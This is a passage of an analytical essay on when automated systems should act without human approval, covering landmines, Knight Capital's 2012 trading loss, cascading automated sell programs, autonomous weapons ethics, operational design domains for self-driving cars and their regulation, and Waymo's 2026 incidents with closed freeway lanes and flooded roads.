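An anti-personnel mine has about the simplest trigger of any weapon. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention covers mines designed to explode when a person steps on them, touches them or comes near. A mine stays where soldiers put it, can only explode, and usually kills or maims one person or a few. It is less dangerous than a naval gun if judged by the harm from a single mistake.

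In this case the missing limit is time. A mine can stay active for decades, according to nonproliferation-elearning.eu's *Anti-personnel landmines*, so it may still be armed after soldiers have left and farmers have returned. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that land mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, after many people returned home following the fall of the Assad government. These totals include explosives other than mines. In 2024, manufactured anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties and improvised mines that the victim sets off caused 2,077, according to MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025).

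A small yearly risk adds up over such periods. Suppose an army lays 1,000 mines, and people set off 1% of the remaining ones each year. That is ten explosions in the first year, which a general might accept in wartime. After 30 years the total is about 260, and most of those explosions probably happen long after the war that justified the minefield.

A timer that disarmed each mine after a month would fix this problem, and a fence would help keep civilians out. A marked minefield with a fence and reliable timers would satisfy the boundedness criterion fairly well. It would still be illegal for the 162 countries bound by the convention, which have undertaken "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty, citing the security situation in their region. That is an argument from necessity, and it doesn't address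 how poorly mines distinguish soldiers from civilians.

### Knight Capital

Trading shares on an exchange is almost as well defined as chess. Every order has a stock, a quantity and a price or a rule for setting one, and the exchange either executes it or doesn't. Yet on 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of automated trading.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how great harm can arise in a narrow situation. Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. On the eighth server, the flag still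 switched it on.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. When the function was reactivated, it kept sending orders even after the customer's order had been filled. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning.

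Each trade was ordinary, but again the effects had no enforced limit, in particular on their running total. Knight had declared a $2 million limit on the account that collected these unwanted positions, but no mechanism blocked new orders when the account exceeded it. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block would have acted almost at once. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which on $2 million would have been only $140,000. A spending cap on a purchasing agent works on the same principle.

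Staff had 45 minutes to intervene, but their attempted fix made things worse. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent them 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but the emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The monitoring screen showed the growing positions but not the limits. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old function started running there too.

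Knight had changed the software without properly testing it, so the case also counts against the fifth premise, that the limits stay as approved. But software faults are common, and the SEC warned that the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. To assess the fourth premise, designers have to ask what happens when the system fails, which they cannot infer from the market being well specified.

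### Systems that set one another off

Knight's trades also affected the prices other traders got. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%, and some traders got better prices than they otherwise would have while others got worse ones. A program at another firm could have worked perfectly and still bought at a price caused by Knight's fault.

One could blame the Knight episode on a single broken router, but automated systems can also cause an extreme outcome together when none of them is broken. Suppose ten firms each own shares in one company, and each has a program that sells a fixed amount, once, if the price falls far enough. The first program sells when the price is 2% below the opening price, the second at 3%, and so on up to 11% for the tenth. Each sale lowers the price by a further 1.5 percentage points.

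Suppose some ordinary bad news lowers the price by 2%. The program with the lowest threshold sells, and the fall reaches 3.5%. That is past the 3% threshold, so a second program sells and takes the fall to 5%, which is past the 4% threshold. All ten programs sell in turn, and the price ends up down 17%. Every program followed its rule and made a single sale of the approved size. If each sale moved the price by only 0.8 points, the selling would stop after the first sale, because a fall of 2.8% would not reach the 3% threshold.

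A small dip therefore becomes a crash if each sale moves the price further than the gap between thresholds. No firm can find out whether this will happen by testing its own program against old prices, since old prices don't react to the program. The second premise, that test results hold throughout the situation, fails because the other programs are part of the situation. Each firm underestimates the worst possible harm for the same reason.

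*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) discusses the same problem in power grids, transport and other infrastructure. Small disruptions can spread through closely connected parts until the whole system fails, which safety researchers call a "normal accident". Disruptions spread especially easily from electricity and communications networks, because so much else depends on both.

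Automatic nuclear retaliation would also be a narrow situation in which great harm is possible. Suppose two rival states each have a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of launching by mistake. If one does, the other detects a real attack and launches as designed. The yearly chance of a nuclear war is then about 2 in 1,000, and each government could remove at most half of that risk by improving its own system.

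Limiting each system separately won't necessarily limit what the systems do together. Somebody has to limit their combined effect, as stock exchanges do when they pause trading after prices fall sharply. An exchange can do this because every trade passes through it, but two nuclear powers have no equivalent body between them.

### Other criteria for granting autonomy

If narrow operating conditions don't limit harm, perhaps officials should use other criteria for autonomy, such as how bad the worst outcome would be, whether anyone could undo it, whether a person would have time to stop a mistake, or how reliable the system has proved.

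Sharma and Pursiainen combine several of these when they match infrastructure tasks to levels of human oversight. They would let a machine balance the load on a power grid without routine human involvement if safeguards make it safe, because this takes milliseconds and people are too slow. For restoring service after a failure, where an error could do major damage, they want a person to approve each action beforehand. They also think greater autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor and interrupt the system. Nobody can interrupt a decision that takes a few milliseconds, so in their load-balancing example the need for speed seems to outweigh that condition.

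The Soviet command system also relied on more than one criterion. Its designers' reliability target was that an unauthorised launch should be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. If that means once in 500,000 years, the rule of three would require 1.5 million years without a failure to demonstrate it. The preliminary command was more practical because it delayed the irreversible step until better evidence would be available.

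The following table shows whether each criterion, applied alone, would favour letting a system act without approval. Some of the entries are debatable.

| System | Bounded situation | Limited worst outcome | Reversible | Time to stop a mistake | Proven reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on the open sea | Yes | Probably: one aircraft | No | Rarely | Partly: many trials, little combat |
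| Nuclear retaliation on warning | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Anti-personnel mine | In trigger and place, not in time | For one mine, not for a minefield | No | No | At exploding, not at sparing civilians |
| Knight's router | Yes | No | Partly: money can be repaid | Yes: 45 minutes | Apparently, until the update |
| Automatic grid balancing | Mostly | No: a wide blackout | Mostly | No | Yes, if engineers can test the safeguards |
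| Waymo's robotaxis | Partly | Yes: a few deaths per crash | No | Rarely | For crashes, not yet for deaths |

The criteria conflict most sharply over nuclear retaliation, where boundedness favours AI autonomy and every other criterion rules it out. Boundedness is therefore not a sufficient criterion by itself.

The alternative criteria also have problems. Requiring reversibility rules out any system that can kill, including robotaxis that crash less often than human drivers. Requiring enough time to stop a mistake rules out Phalanx when an attack is too fast for people to respond, which is the situation for which people want an automatic gun. That requirement would also have favoured Knight's router, since 45 minutes is plenty of time for staff who know what is wrong to stop it. A software change can immediately make a good reliability record irrelevant.

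The most direct test of the fourth premise is the size of the worst outcome, but the result depends on whether one counts a single mine, which passes, or a country full of them, which does not. Estimating the worst outcome also requires knowing what a system might encounter and what it is connected to, which is much easier in a bounded situation. Boundedness therefore helps engineers estimate the worst harm, even though it does not reduce it.

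### Choosing people as targets

Some people object to letting machines make certain decisions at all, however narrow the situation and however small the expected harm. The usual example is the decision to kill a particular person. If a weapon fires because someone's shape or face matches a profile, that person dies without anyone having considered whether they should. They think such a killing is wrong because of how it was decided, so a more accurate weapon wouldn't resolve their objection.

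The objection fits several existing rules better than a calculation of harm does. The mine ban has no exception for well-fenced minefields, and the American exemption for point defence covers only "materiel targets". The ICRC's proposed ban covers autonomous weapons that a person can trigger by "presence, proximity or contact", the same words the mine treaty uses.

One reply is that outcomes are what matter, above all to the people at risk. Suppose that soldiers wrongly kill a civilian in 5% of strikes and an autonomous weapon does so in 2%. Over 1,000 strikes, insisting on a human decision would lead to 30 more civilian deaths. It is hard to justify those deaths to the people at risk by saying that being chosen by a human preserves their dignity.

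The objector can reply that a weapon that needs no operators is easier to use often, so it could kill more civilians in total even if it kills fewer per strike. At 2 civilian deaths per 100 strikes, 3,000 strikes would kill 60 civilians, while 1,000 strikes at 5 deaths per 100 would kill 50. Capping the number of strikes would answer this objection, but not the claim that people are owed some consideration before others kill them, just as a defendant is owed a hearing even if a statistical formula would convict fewer innocent people.

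Wood (2026), writing in *Ethics and Information Technology*, argues that the human decision remains, because commanders choose the area, time and type of target, and a weapon that follows those choices extends their will, much as a thermostat carries out the wishes of whoever sets it. Wood argues that requiring human control of every individual attack, as Human Rights Watch does, would also rule out anti-missile systems that hardly anyone objects to. The requirement would also count against long-range artillery, since the crew can't see exactly who will be where the shells land.

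Wood requires commanders to know a weapon's weaknesses, so that they don't send one that confuses tanks with bulldozers to a place near a building site, and rules out weapons that keep learning while in use. A commander who ignored such precautions would clearly be to blame, which is a good answer to the worry that nobody would be responsible. But a commander can be responsible for a strike without having considered the person it kills, and may only have approved a target profile an hour earlier.

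Artillery gunners don't consider each victim either, so anyone who objects to autonomous weapons on that ground must also condemn a good deal of ordinary warfare or explain why shelling a position is different from selecting a person. The difference may be that gunners judge a place they have reason to attack, while the weapon's program selects an individual by a sign such as a uniform or a rifle. A wounded soldier may still be wearing the uniform, and one who is about to surrender may still be holding the rifle. Shorter missions and smaller areas would make such mistakes rarer, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks a person should make the choice and therefore wants a rule against targeting people in addition to any limits on the situation.

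## Operational design domains for self-driving cars, compared with point defence

Robotaxis are not meant to hit anyone, so the objection to machines that choose people as targets does not apply to them. But they weigh around two tonnes and share the street with people who never agreed to take part, so their makers also have to justify letting them act without human approval. The car industry has developed the idea of a bounded situation further than anyone else. Engineers have standardised how to describe the conditions in which a car may drive itself, and governments are writing rules based on those descriptions.

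### What a domain contains

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from the engineering standard J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018). An ODD is the set of operating conditions in which a driving system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, place, time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives itself only inside a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts by day along a set route from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away. SAE replaced this edition in 2021. In EU law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses nearly the same definition.

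An ODD covers less than an operating envelope, which also includes the system's tasks and actions. Car makers hardly need to state these, because the task is always driving and the actions are steering, accelerating, braking and signalling. Anyone who applies the idea to a system with a more open-ended task has to describe the task and actions too.

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), sorts the conditions in an operational design domain (ODD) into scenery, environment and moving objects. Scenery is whatever stays in place, such as lanes, junctions, signs and road surfaces. It includes traffic lights and opening bridges, which change but stay where they are. The environment covers weather, particles in the air, lighting and the car's data connections. Moving objects are the other road users and the car itself.

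ISO requires objective boundaries, so that people who read the same description agree on which conditions it covers. "Rain up to 10 mm per hour" would meet this requirement, but "no heavy rain" would not.

ISO also distinguishes the ODD, the conditions a car is designed for, from the "target operational domain", the real conditions in the place where it will work. If a company designs its cars for dry roads and sends them to a city where it snows, snow is in the target domain but not the ODD, and the company needs a plan for snowy days.

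### A short domain for a robotaxi

The following made-up domain uses ISO's groups. A real one would be much longer.

| Group | Condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Area | 60 square kilometres of mapped city streets |
| Scenery | Roads | Paved, with a speed limit of up to 60 km/h and no railway crossings |
| Scenery | Roadworks | At least one marked lane open |
| Environment | Rain | Up to 10 mm per hour |
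| Environment | Snow and ice | None, and air temperature above 3°C |
| Environment | Visibility | At least 150 m |
| Environment | Lighting | Daylight or working street lights |
| Environment | Connection | Working mobile link to the company |
| Moving objects | Other road users | Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, but no more than 20 people on the road ahead |
| Moving objects | The car | No faster than 60 km/h |

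All ten conditions must hold at once. EVKX's *Operational Design Domain* (2026) points out that a car can be inside its service area and still be outside its ODD because visibility or the state of the road has changed. Suppose the car can always keep to its area, its roads and its speed limit, and each of the other seven conditions holds 98% of the time. If the seven vary independently, they all hold together only about 87% of the time (0.98⁷). Bad conditions tend to arrive together, as rain and poor visibility do, so the true figure would probably be higher. But even if all seven always failed at the same time, the car would be outside its ODD 2% of the time, or about half an hour a day.

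A description this long can still omit something important. Suppose wet leaves cover a street on a mild autumn morning after the rain has stopped. The car normally brakes at 4 m/s² and stops from 60 km/h in 35 m. If the leaves cut its braking to 2 m/s², it needs 69 m. The street meets all ten conditions, so a car that monitored them perfectly would not slow down.

The fault here is in the description of the domain, the subject of the first premise, so better detection of domain exits would not fix it. ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD will cover everything that can happen where a car is used. It recommends objective boundaries and a fallback for when the car leaves its domain, but these help only with conditions that somebody listed. Engineers would need a more general safeguard against the leaves, such as a sensor that slows the car whenever its wheels slip, whatever the cause.

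### Testing, monitoring and fallback

According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, developers have to show something close to the second and third premises of the argument for autonomy. If they can't provide enough assurance that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, they may need to narrow those conditions.

The developer first declares the domain, then derives test scenarios from it. ISO's standard calls for scenarios outside the domain as well as inside it, because testers must check that the system stays off, or switches itself off, where it should. Once the car is in service, its software compares live conditions with the declared ones. If they no longer match, it performs a fallback.

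The European Commission's regulation requires a fully automated vehicle to recognise conditions including rain, snow, fog, light, road markings and type of road. The vehicle must respond when a condition of its operational design domain no longer holds, and must be able to anticipate leaving that domain.

Anticipation matters because the nearest safe place to stop may be some way ahead. Suppose the robotaxi is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the nearest such place is 1.5 km away, and the rain is getting heavier by 3 mm per hour every minute. The car takes 100 seconds to get there, during which the rain increases by 5 mm per hour. To park before the rain reaches the limit of 10 mm per hour, the car has to abandon its trip when the rain reaches 5 mm per hour. With this margin, it will also stop for many showers that would never have reached the limit. The car can also leave its operational design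 domain without warning, for instance when a lorry ahead sheds its load.

False exits, in which a car wrongly appears to have left its operational design domain, are also a nuisance and sometimes a hazard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which adds rules for cars that park themselves, lets a car continue its trip if a brief error in its estimated position caused the false exit and the car then confirms that it is still inside its domain.

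J3016's levels of automation run from 0 to 5 and describe what the person and the system each have to do. At levels 1 and 2, a person supervises throughout and performs any fallback. At level 3, the system does all the driving inside its ODD, but a user must be ready to take over when asked, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At level 4, the system has to perform the fallback itself. Level 5 is the same but has no ODD limits.

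A higher level does not mean a larger domain. A level 2 feature can have a very broad domain because the driver makes up for the feature's weaknesses, while a level 4 shuttle may be confined to one campus. The level also does not measure how well the system drives, because J3016 classifies a feature by the role its designers intend for it and sets no performance requirements.

### What counts as a safe stop

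The fallback at level 4 ends in a "minimal risk condition", which EU law defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Under J3016, this can mean anything from stopping in the car's current path to driving back to the depot. A car parked in a lay-by is in little danger, but one stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night may cause a crash.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposed splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best the driving system can achieve in its present state. The *expected* condition is the best a working driving system could achieve, given the road and the state of the rest of the vehicle. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane, since no driver could do better. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the attainable condition may be a stop in the lane, but the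 expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, because the rest of the car could still get there. The driving system has then failed, even if it did the best it could.

Without this distinction, the definition of level 4 is circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever a system can achieve at the time, every system that reliably stops somewhere achieves it, however badly designed. The Stanford centre concedes that its proposal has a drawback, which is that someone has to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the car begins. It isn't obvious which side a brake actuator falls on.

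Regulators differ on where a self-driving car must stop when it cannot continue. The EU requires the "safest possible place", taking account of the traffic and the road. China's new mandatory standard, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, requires a stop at the roadside or in another safe area, but accepts the current lane if the failure is too severe for that. It applies much the same rule to level 3 cars when the user does not take over. This is stricter than accepting any stop, but a car blinded by a deer could presumably still comply by halting in its lane. The new UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a car must reach this condition but not how, or its exact final state, although it should be fully stopped with its parking brake on.

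### Who checks the declaration

In the United States, no federal agency approves an ODD before a company sells or deploys a car. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment, and the regulator can order a recall if a defect appears later. States control access to their roads, and California requires companies to specify their ODD when they apply for a permit. A vehicle that departs from the federal standards needs an exemption. In July 2026, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026).

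Federal rules may become more specific. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. The road safety regulator also plans to seek public comment on repeatable tests of driving ability. It expects these tests to account for where the system would be the sole driver.

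In the EU, a national authority or its technical service assesses a self-driving system against a 2022 regulation before the system can be sold. The manufacturer sets the operational design domain and submits its safety evidence. The regulation covers only driving in a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two points, and parking. Member states still decide where such vehicles may operate.

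Until this year, the EU's rules for driverless vehicles also limited each type to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026 the Commission began to lift the cap, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car leaves its user at the entrance and finds a space by itself. The Commission justified the change by saying that the technology was ready and that UN rules on steering and braking now accommodated it. But valet parking is also the narrowest of the three uses. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, from which it can stop in about 9 m if it brakes at 4 m/s². It must also avoid hitting anything in its path, a requirement that nobody could reasonably impose on a car on an open road.

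The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The first is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The second is a global technical regulation that countries such as the United States and China can use as a basis for their own rules. According to Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the draft required manufacturers to describe the operational design domain's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and traffic.

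Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and a "safety case" than on fixed tests with a pass mark. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The co-chair of the group that drafted the texts explained this approach in a session record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The approach is sensible for a system that meets more situations than any list of tests could cover, but it makes the result depend heavily on how well the authority can judge the manufacturer's argument.

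China published GB 44721-2026, its mandatory standard for automated driving systems, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types of level 3 and level 4 vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) describes three checks: a review of the company, an audit of its safety dossier, and third-party tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on public roads. The industry ministry enforces the standard by refusing approval to vehicles that fail. Manufacturers must also tell users the system's limits.

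In all these systems, the manufacturer defines the ODD, and officials mainly judge whether the car is safe within it and responds properly at the edge. For valet parking, an EU authority can demand extra test scenarios, but only within the ODD, so the tests may miss a condition that the manufacturer never thought of. Manufacturers also have mixed incentives, because a broader domain brings in more passengers and produces fewer exits but takes more testing and is harder to get approved.

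### Robotaxis and naval guns compared

| | Robotaxi | Phalanx on a warship |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the conditions are met | Mainly the car's software, throughout the trip | The captain and crew, usually before an attack |
| Is an adversary trying to break them | Rarely | Yes |
| Is stopping safe | Usually, but it depends where | Often not: the ship may be hit |
| Operating evidence | Hundreds of millions of miles | Many trials, few real attacks |
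| Who bears the risk | Passengers and everyone else on the road | The crew, and anyone near the line of fire |
| Why people want autonomy | Cost, convenience and perhaps fewer crashes | People are too slow |

Deciding to send out a robotaxi is like the captain's decision to switch on automatic mode. In J3016's terms, a dispatcher checks that a driverless vehicle is ready before engaging the system, and a company can keep its whole fleet indoors when forecasters expect snow. But a car's surroundings change from street to street. If 1,000 cars each check their conditions ten times a second for ten hours a day, the fleet makes 360 million checks daily. People can't make that many checks, so for a robotaxi the third premise depends on software.

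Roads are easier than battles for an autonomous system in one respect, because most hazards on them are not deliberate. An enemy seeks out a system's weaknesses, but fog does not form at a junction because a car performs badly there. A car's past performance is therefore a fair guide to its future performance, at least on the same streets. Some hazards are still deliberate, as when a prankster immobilises a car by leaving a traffic cone on its bonnet. A hacker who found a flaw in the software might also exploit it in every car at once, which is why the EU requires protection against unauthorised access.

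Being able to stop is an even bigger advantage for the car. A company that isn't sure whether its cars can cope with some condition can have them pull over, which makes the passenger late, whereas a crew that holds fire because it isn't sure about an approaching object may lose the ship. Still, a stopped car can be in the way, and the safest place for its passengers may be where an ambulance needs to go. The US Department of Transportation has urged developers to keep their vehicles from interfering with police cars, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

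Robotaxi companies also learn faster than navies. Under the EU regulation, a driverless vehicle has to record every fallback manoeuvre with its time, position and software version, so engineers can study domain exits directly. A company can start with a few cars in an easy district and add harder districts as the evidence comes in, but a navy cannot choose to face easier attacks first. After the UN vote, the motoring federation FIA said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that "operational experience" would be the true test of these systems. Relying on experience is reasonable when the early mistakes are small and the road users they might affect have some protection.

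The car needs a different justification because of those road users. Phalanx protects the people on board at some risk to people outside, and most navies would accept that trade during an attack. EU law forbids driverless vehicles from ranking the lives of people outside below those of their occupants. Pedestrians bear the risk without getting a ride, and they cannot switch the system off.

Necessity doesn't justify a robotaxi either, because people drive well enough in the time available. Regulators therefore compare robotaxis with human drivers. The EU treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of manual driving in comparable services and situations, and China's standard requires at least the safety of a competent, attentive driver. A point-defence gun has to meet a lower standard, since it only has to do better than a crew with too little time to respond.

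In both cases, permission depends on someone having tested the system in the relevant conditions, and on the system not changing afterwards. The Pentagon requires a new review when an approved weapon's algorithms or operating environment change substantially. Cars under this kind of regulation don't keep learning on the road, according to a UN working document that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, and a company that retrains its software must validate the new version and submit it for assessment.

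A robotaxi can't rely on an equivalent of the captain's switch, because it has no crew on board to judge whether conditions suit automatic mode. It must therefore detect when it leaves its operational design domain. Its testers have to stage such exits, by covering a camera, driving into fog or closing a road without warning, and measure how often the car detects them and where it stops. Phalanx doesn't need an equivalent test, because the ship's crew is relied on to recognise unsuitable conditions such as a busy strait.

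## What robotaxi incidents show about leaving the design domain

Testers can stage only the ways of leaving the design domain that they think of. Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough on public roads to encounter others, and some of these incidents are well documented because the company has to report defects and answer regulators' questions. The incidents test the third premise, that a system either acts only inside the situation it was designed for or detects that it has left and falls back safely. The same fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers do.

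### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21, which means about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

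Waymo's own researchers estimated the human rates from police records, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, they also added back the 32% that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police. The resulting benchmark ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. They did not correct the comparison of serious crashes for unreported ones, and this omission, if anything, favours the human drivers.

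For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the US-based Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the crash reports that robotaxi companies had sent to the federal government and judged whether a reasonable driver would have told the police about each crash. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard, since companies also report scrapes that most people would ignore. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, close to the company's own figure of 82%. For all crashes worth reporting, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers' rate, though the sample was small.

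Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison over 7.1 million miles that found an 80% reduction in injury crashes. The reduction is still about that size after 38 times the distance, with new software and new cities.

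All these studies count crashes or claims, so they miss a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it. They also provide little evidence about freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, and the company's human benchmark excludes them.

### A domain with few exclusions

California makes robotaxi companies publish their operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which their cars are designed to drive themselves. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) includes every type of road a taxi might use, every speed limit, every hour of the day, and all rain and fog. It firmly excludes only areas outside the map and widespread snow or ice on the road. This ODD is fairly well defined but not narrow.

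The domain is so wide that cars rarely leave it, at least formally, since even a blackout or a flooded street is inside it. The company then has to show that its cars can handle nearly anything a city can produce, so the argument depends more on the second premise, that test results hold throughout the situation. In practice, Waymo works within tighter limits. Under the statement, it can restrict its cars at certain times, in certain weather or around certain road features, and a car that meets conditions outside those limits should reach a minimal risk condition, a stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The statement does not list these limits, and Waymo can change them at any time.

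| Incident | Was the condition inside the domain? | Did the cars detect it? | Was the response safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes, Phoenix and the Bay Area | Freeways were, but closed lanes are off limits to ordinary traffic | Often not | No, they drove on at speed |
| Flooded road, San Antonio | Apparently, until Waymo changed its limits that day | Yes | No, the car slowed down and drove in |
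| Dark traffic signals, San Francisco | Yes | Yes | Usually for one car, but not for hundreds |

The California statement does not apply in Texas or Arizona, so the table's first answer for San Antonio is based on Waymo's recall report. The first answer for Phoenix is based on the fact that Waymo was running a freeway service there.

### Closed freeway lanes

A robotaxi cannot fall back if it doesn't detect a problem. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more such events happened on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made its cars better at recognising closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way.

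These details come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo said the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Only the first cause is an undetected exit from the design domain. A better detector would not correct the second, which is a mistake about which danger matters more.

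The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so Waymo could in principle have put them on its maps. It cannot map every closure in advance, because road crews move cones and police close lanes after a crash. A car therefore also has to recognise closures from its sensor data, perhaps at night and at 65 mph.

The events also came in clusters, with five on one day and seven on another. Because the cars ran the same software, the seven entries in one day may be correlated and count as little more than one independent failure.

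Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. The new version recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Slowing down is a sensible safeguard because it works even when the software is unsure. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, began resuming freeway trips on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

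The problem came back within five months. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company issued another recall because its cars had driven into closed lanes (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). By the end of the month, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over closed lanes and failures to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Any tests the June software passed did not cover the full variety of closures.

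### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The report does not name the city, but Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* describes an incident in San Antonio in late April in which water swept an empty Waymo car into a creek.

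The car detected the floodwater but responded to it incorrectly. Waymo said that on faster roads, its cars tended to slow down for such water without stopping. This car could have scored perfectly on a test that measured only how often the cars detect floods.

The recall report leaves the cause blank, but an engineer might prefer slowing to stopping because most water on a road is shallow and a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. Suppose 1 in 200 patches of doubtful water is impassable, each unnecessary stop has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious crash, and driving into deep water causes serious harm half the time. Stopping for all 200 patches then causes about 0.2 serious crashes and prevents 0.5 cases of serious harm, so stopping is better. If only 1 patch in 2,000 is impassable, stopping for all of them causes about two serious crashes and still prevents only 0.5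 cases of serious harm, so slowing down is better. The right response depends on how well the car can judge depth, which is difficult when the water hides the road.

### Narrowing the domain as a remedy

On the day of the flood, without waiting for better software, Waymo narrowed its "approved scope of operation" to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It applied the new limits to all 3,791 affected vehicles that day, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, NHTSA noted that the permanent remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

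Waymo also restricted freeway driving on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area events, and began installing new software four weeks later. In both cases, the company could stop its cars from driving in a condition much faster than it could update them to handle it. This is an advantage of defining where a system may act. Waymo could act quickly because it owns its cars and chooses their routes, whereas an ordinary car maker would have had to ask thousands of owners to stay off certain roads.

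Despite the flood restriction, another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road during a storm in Atlanta on 20 May. Waymo said the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". It also said the roads flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, watch or advisory, which are among the signals the company uses to prepare its fleet (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's filing describes the interim remedy as restrictions on operation, so the failure was at least partly in knowing when to apply them, although The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* concluded that a software patch had failed.

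A restriction is only as reliable as the information that triggers it. Waymo can exclude freeways almost perfectly because it always knows whether a route uses one. But it has to predict flooding, which depends on rain, drains and the slope of the street. If alerts arrive before four floods in five, the restriction still leaves a fifth of them to the car's software, whose handling of floods was defective.

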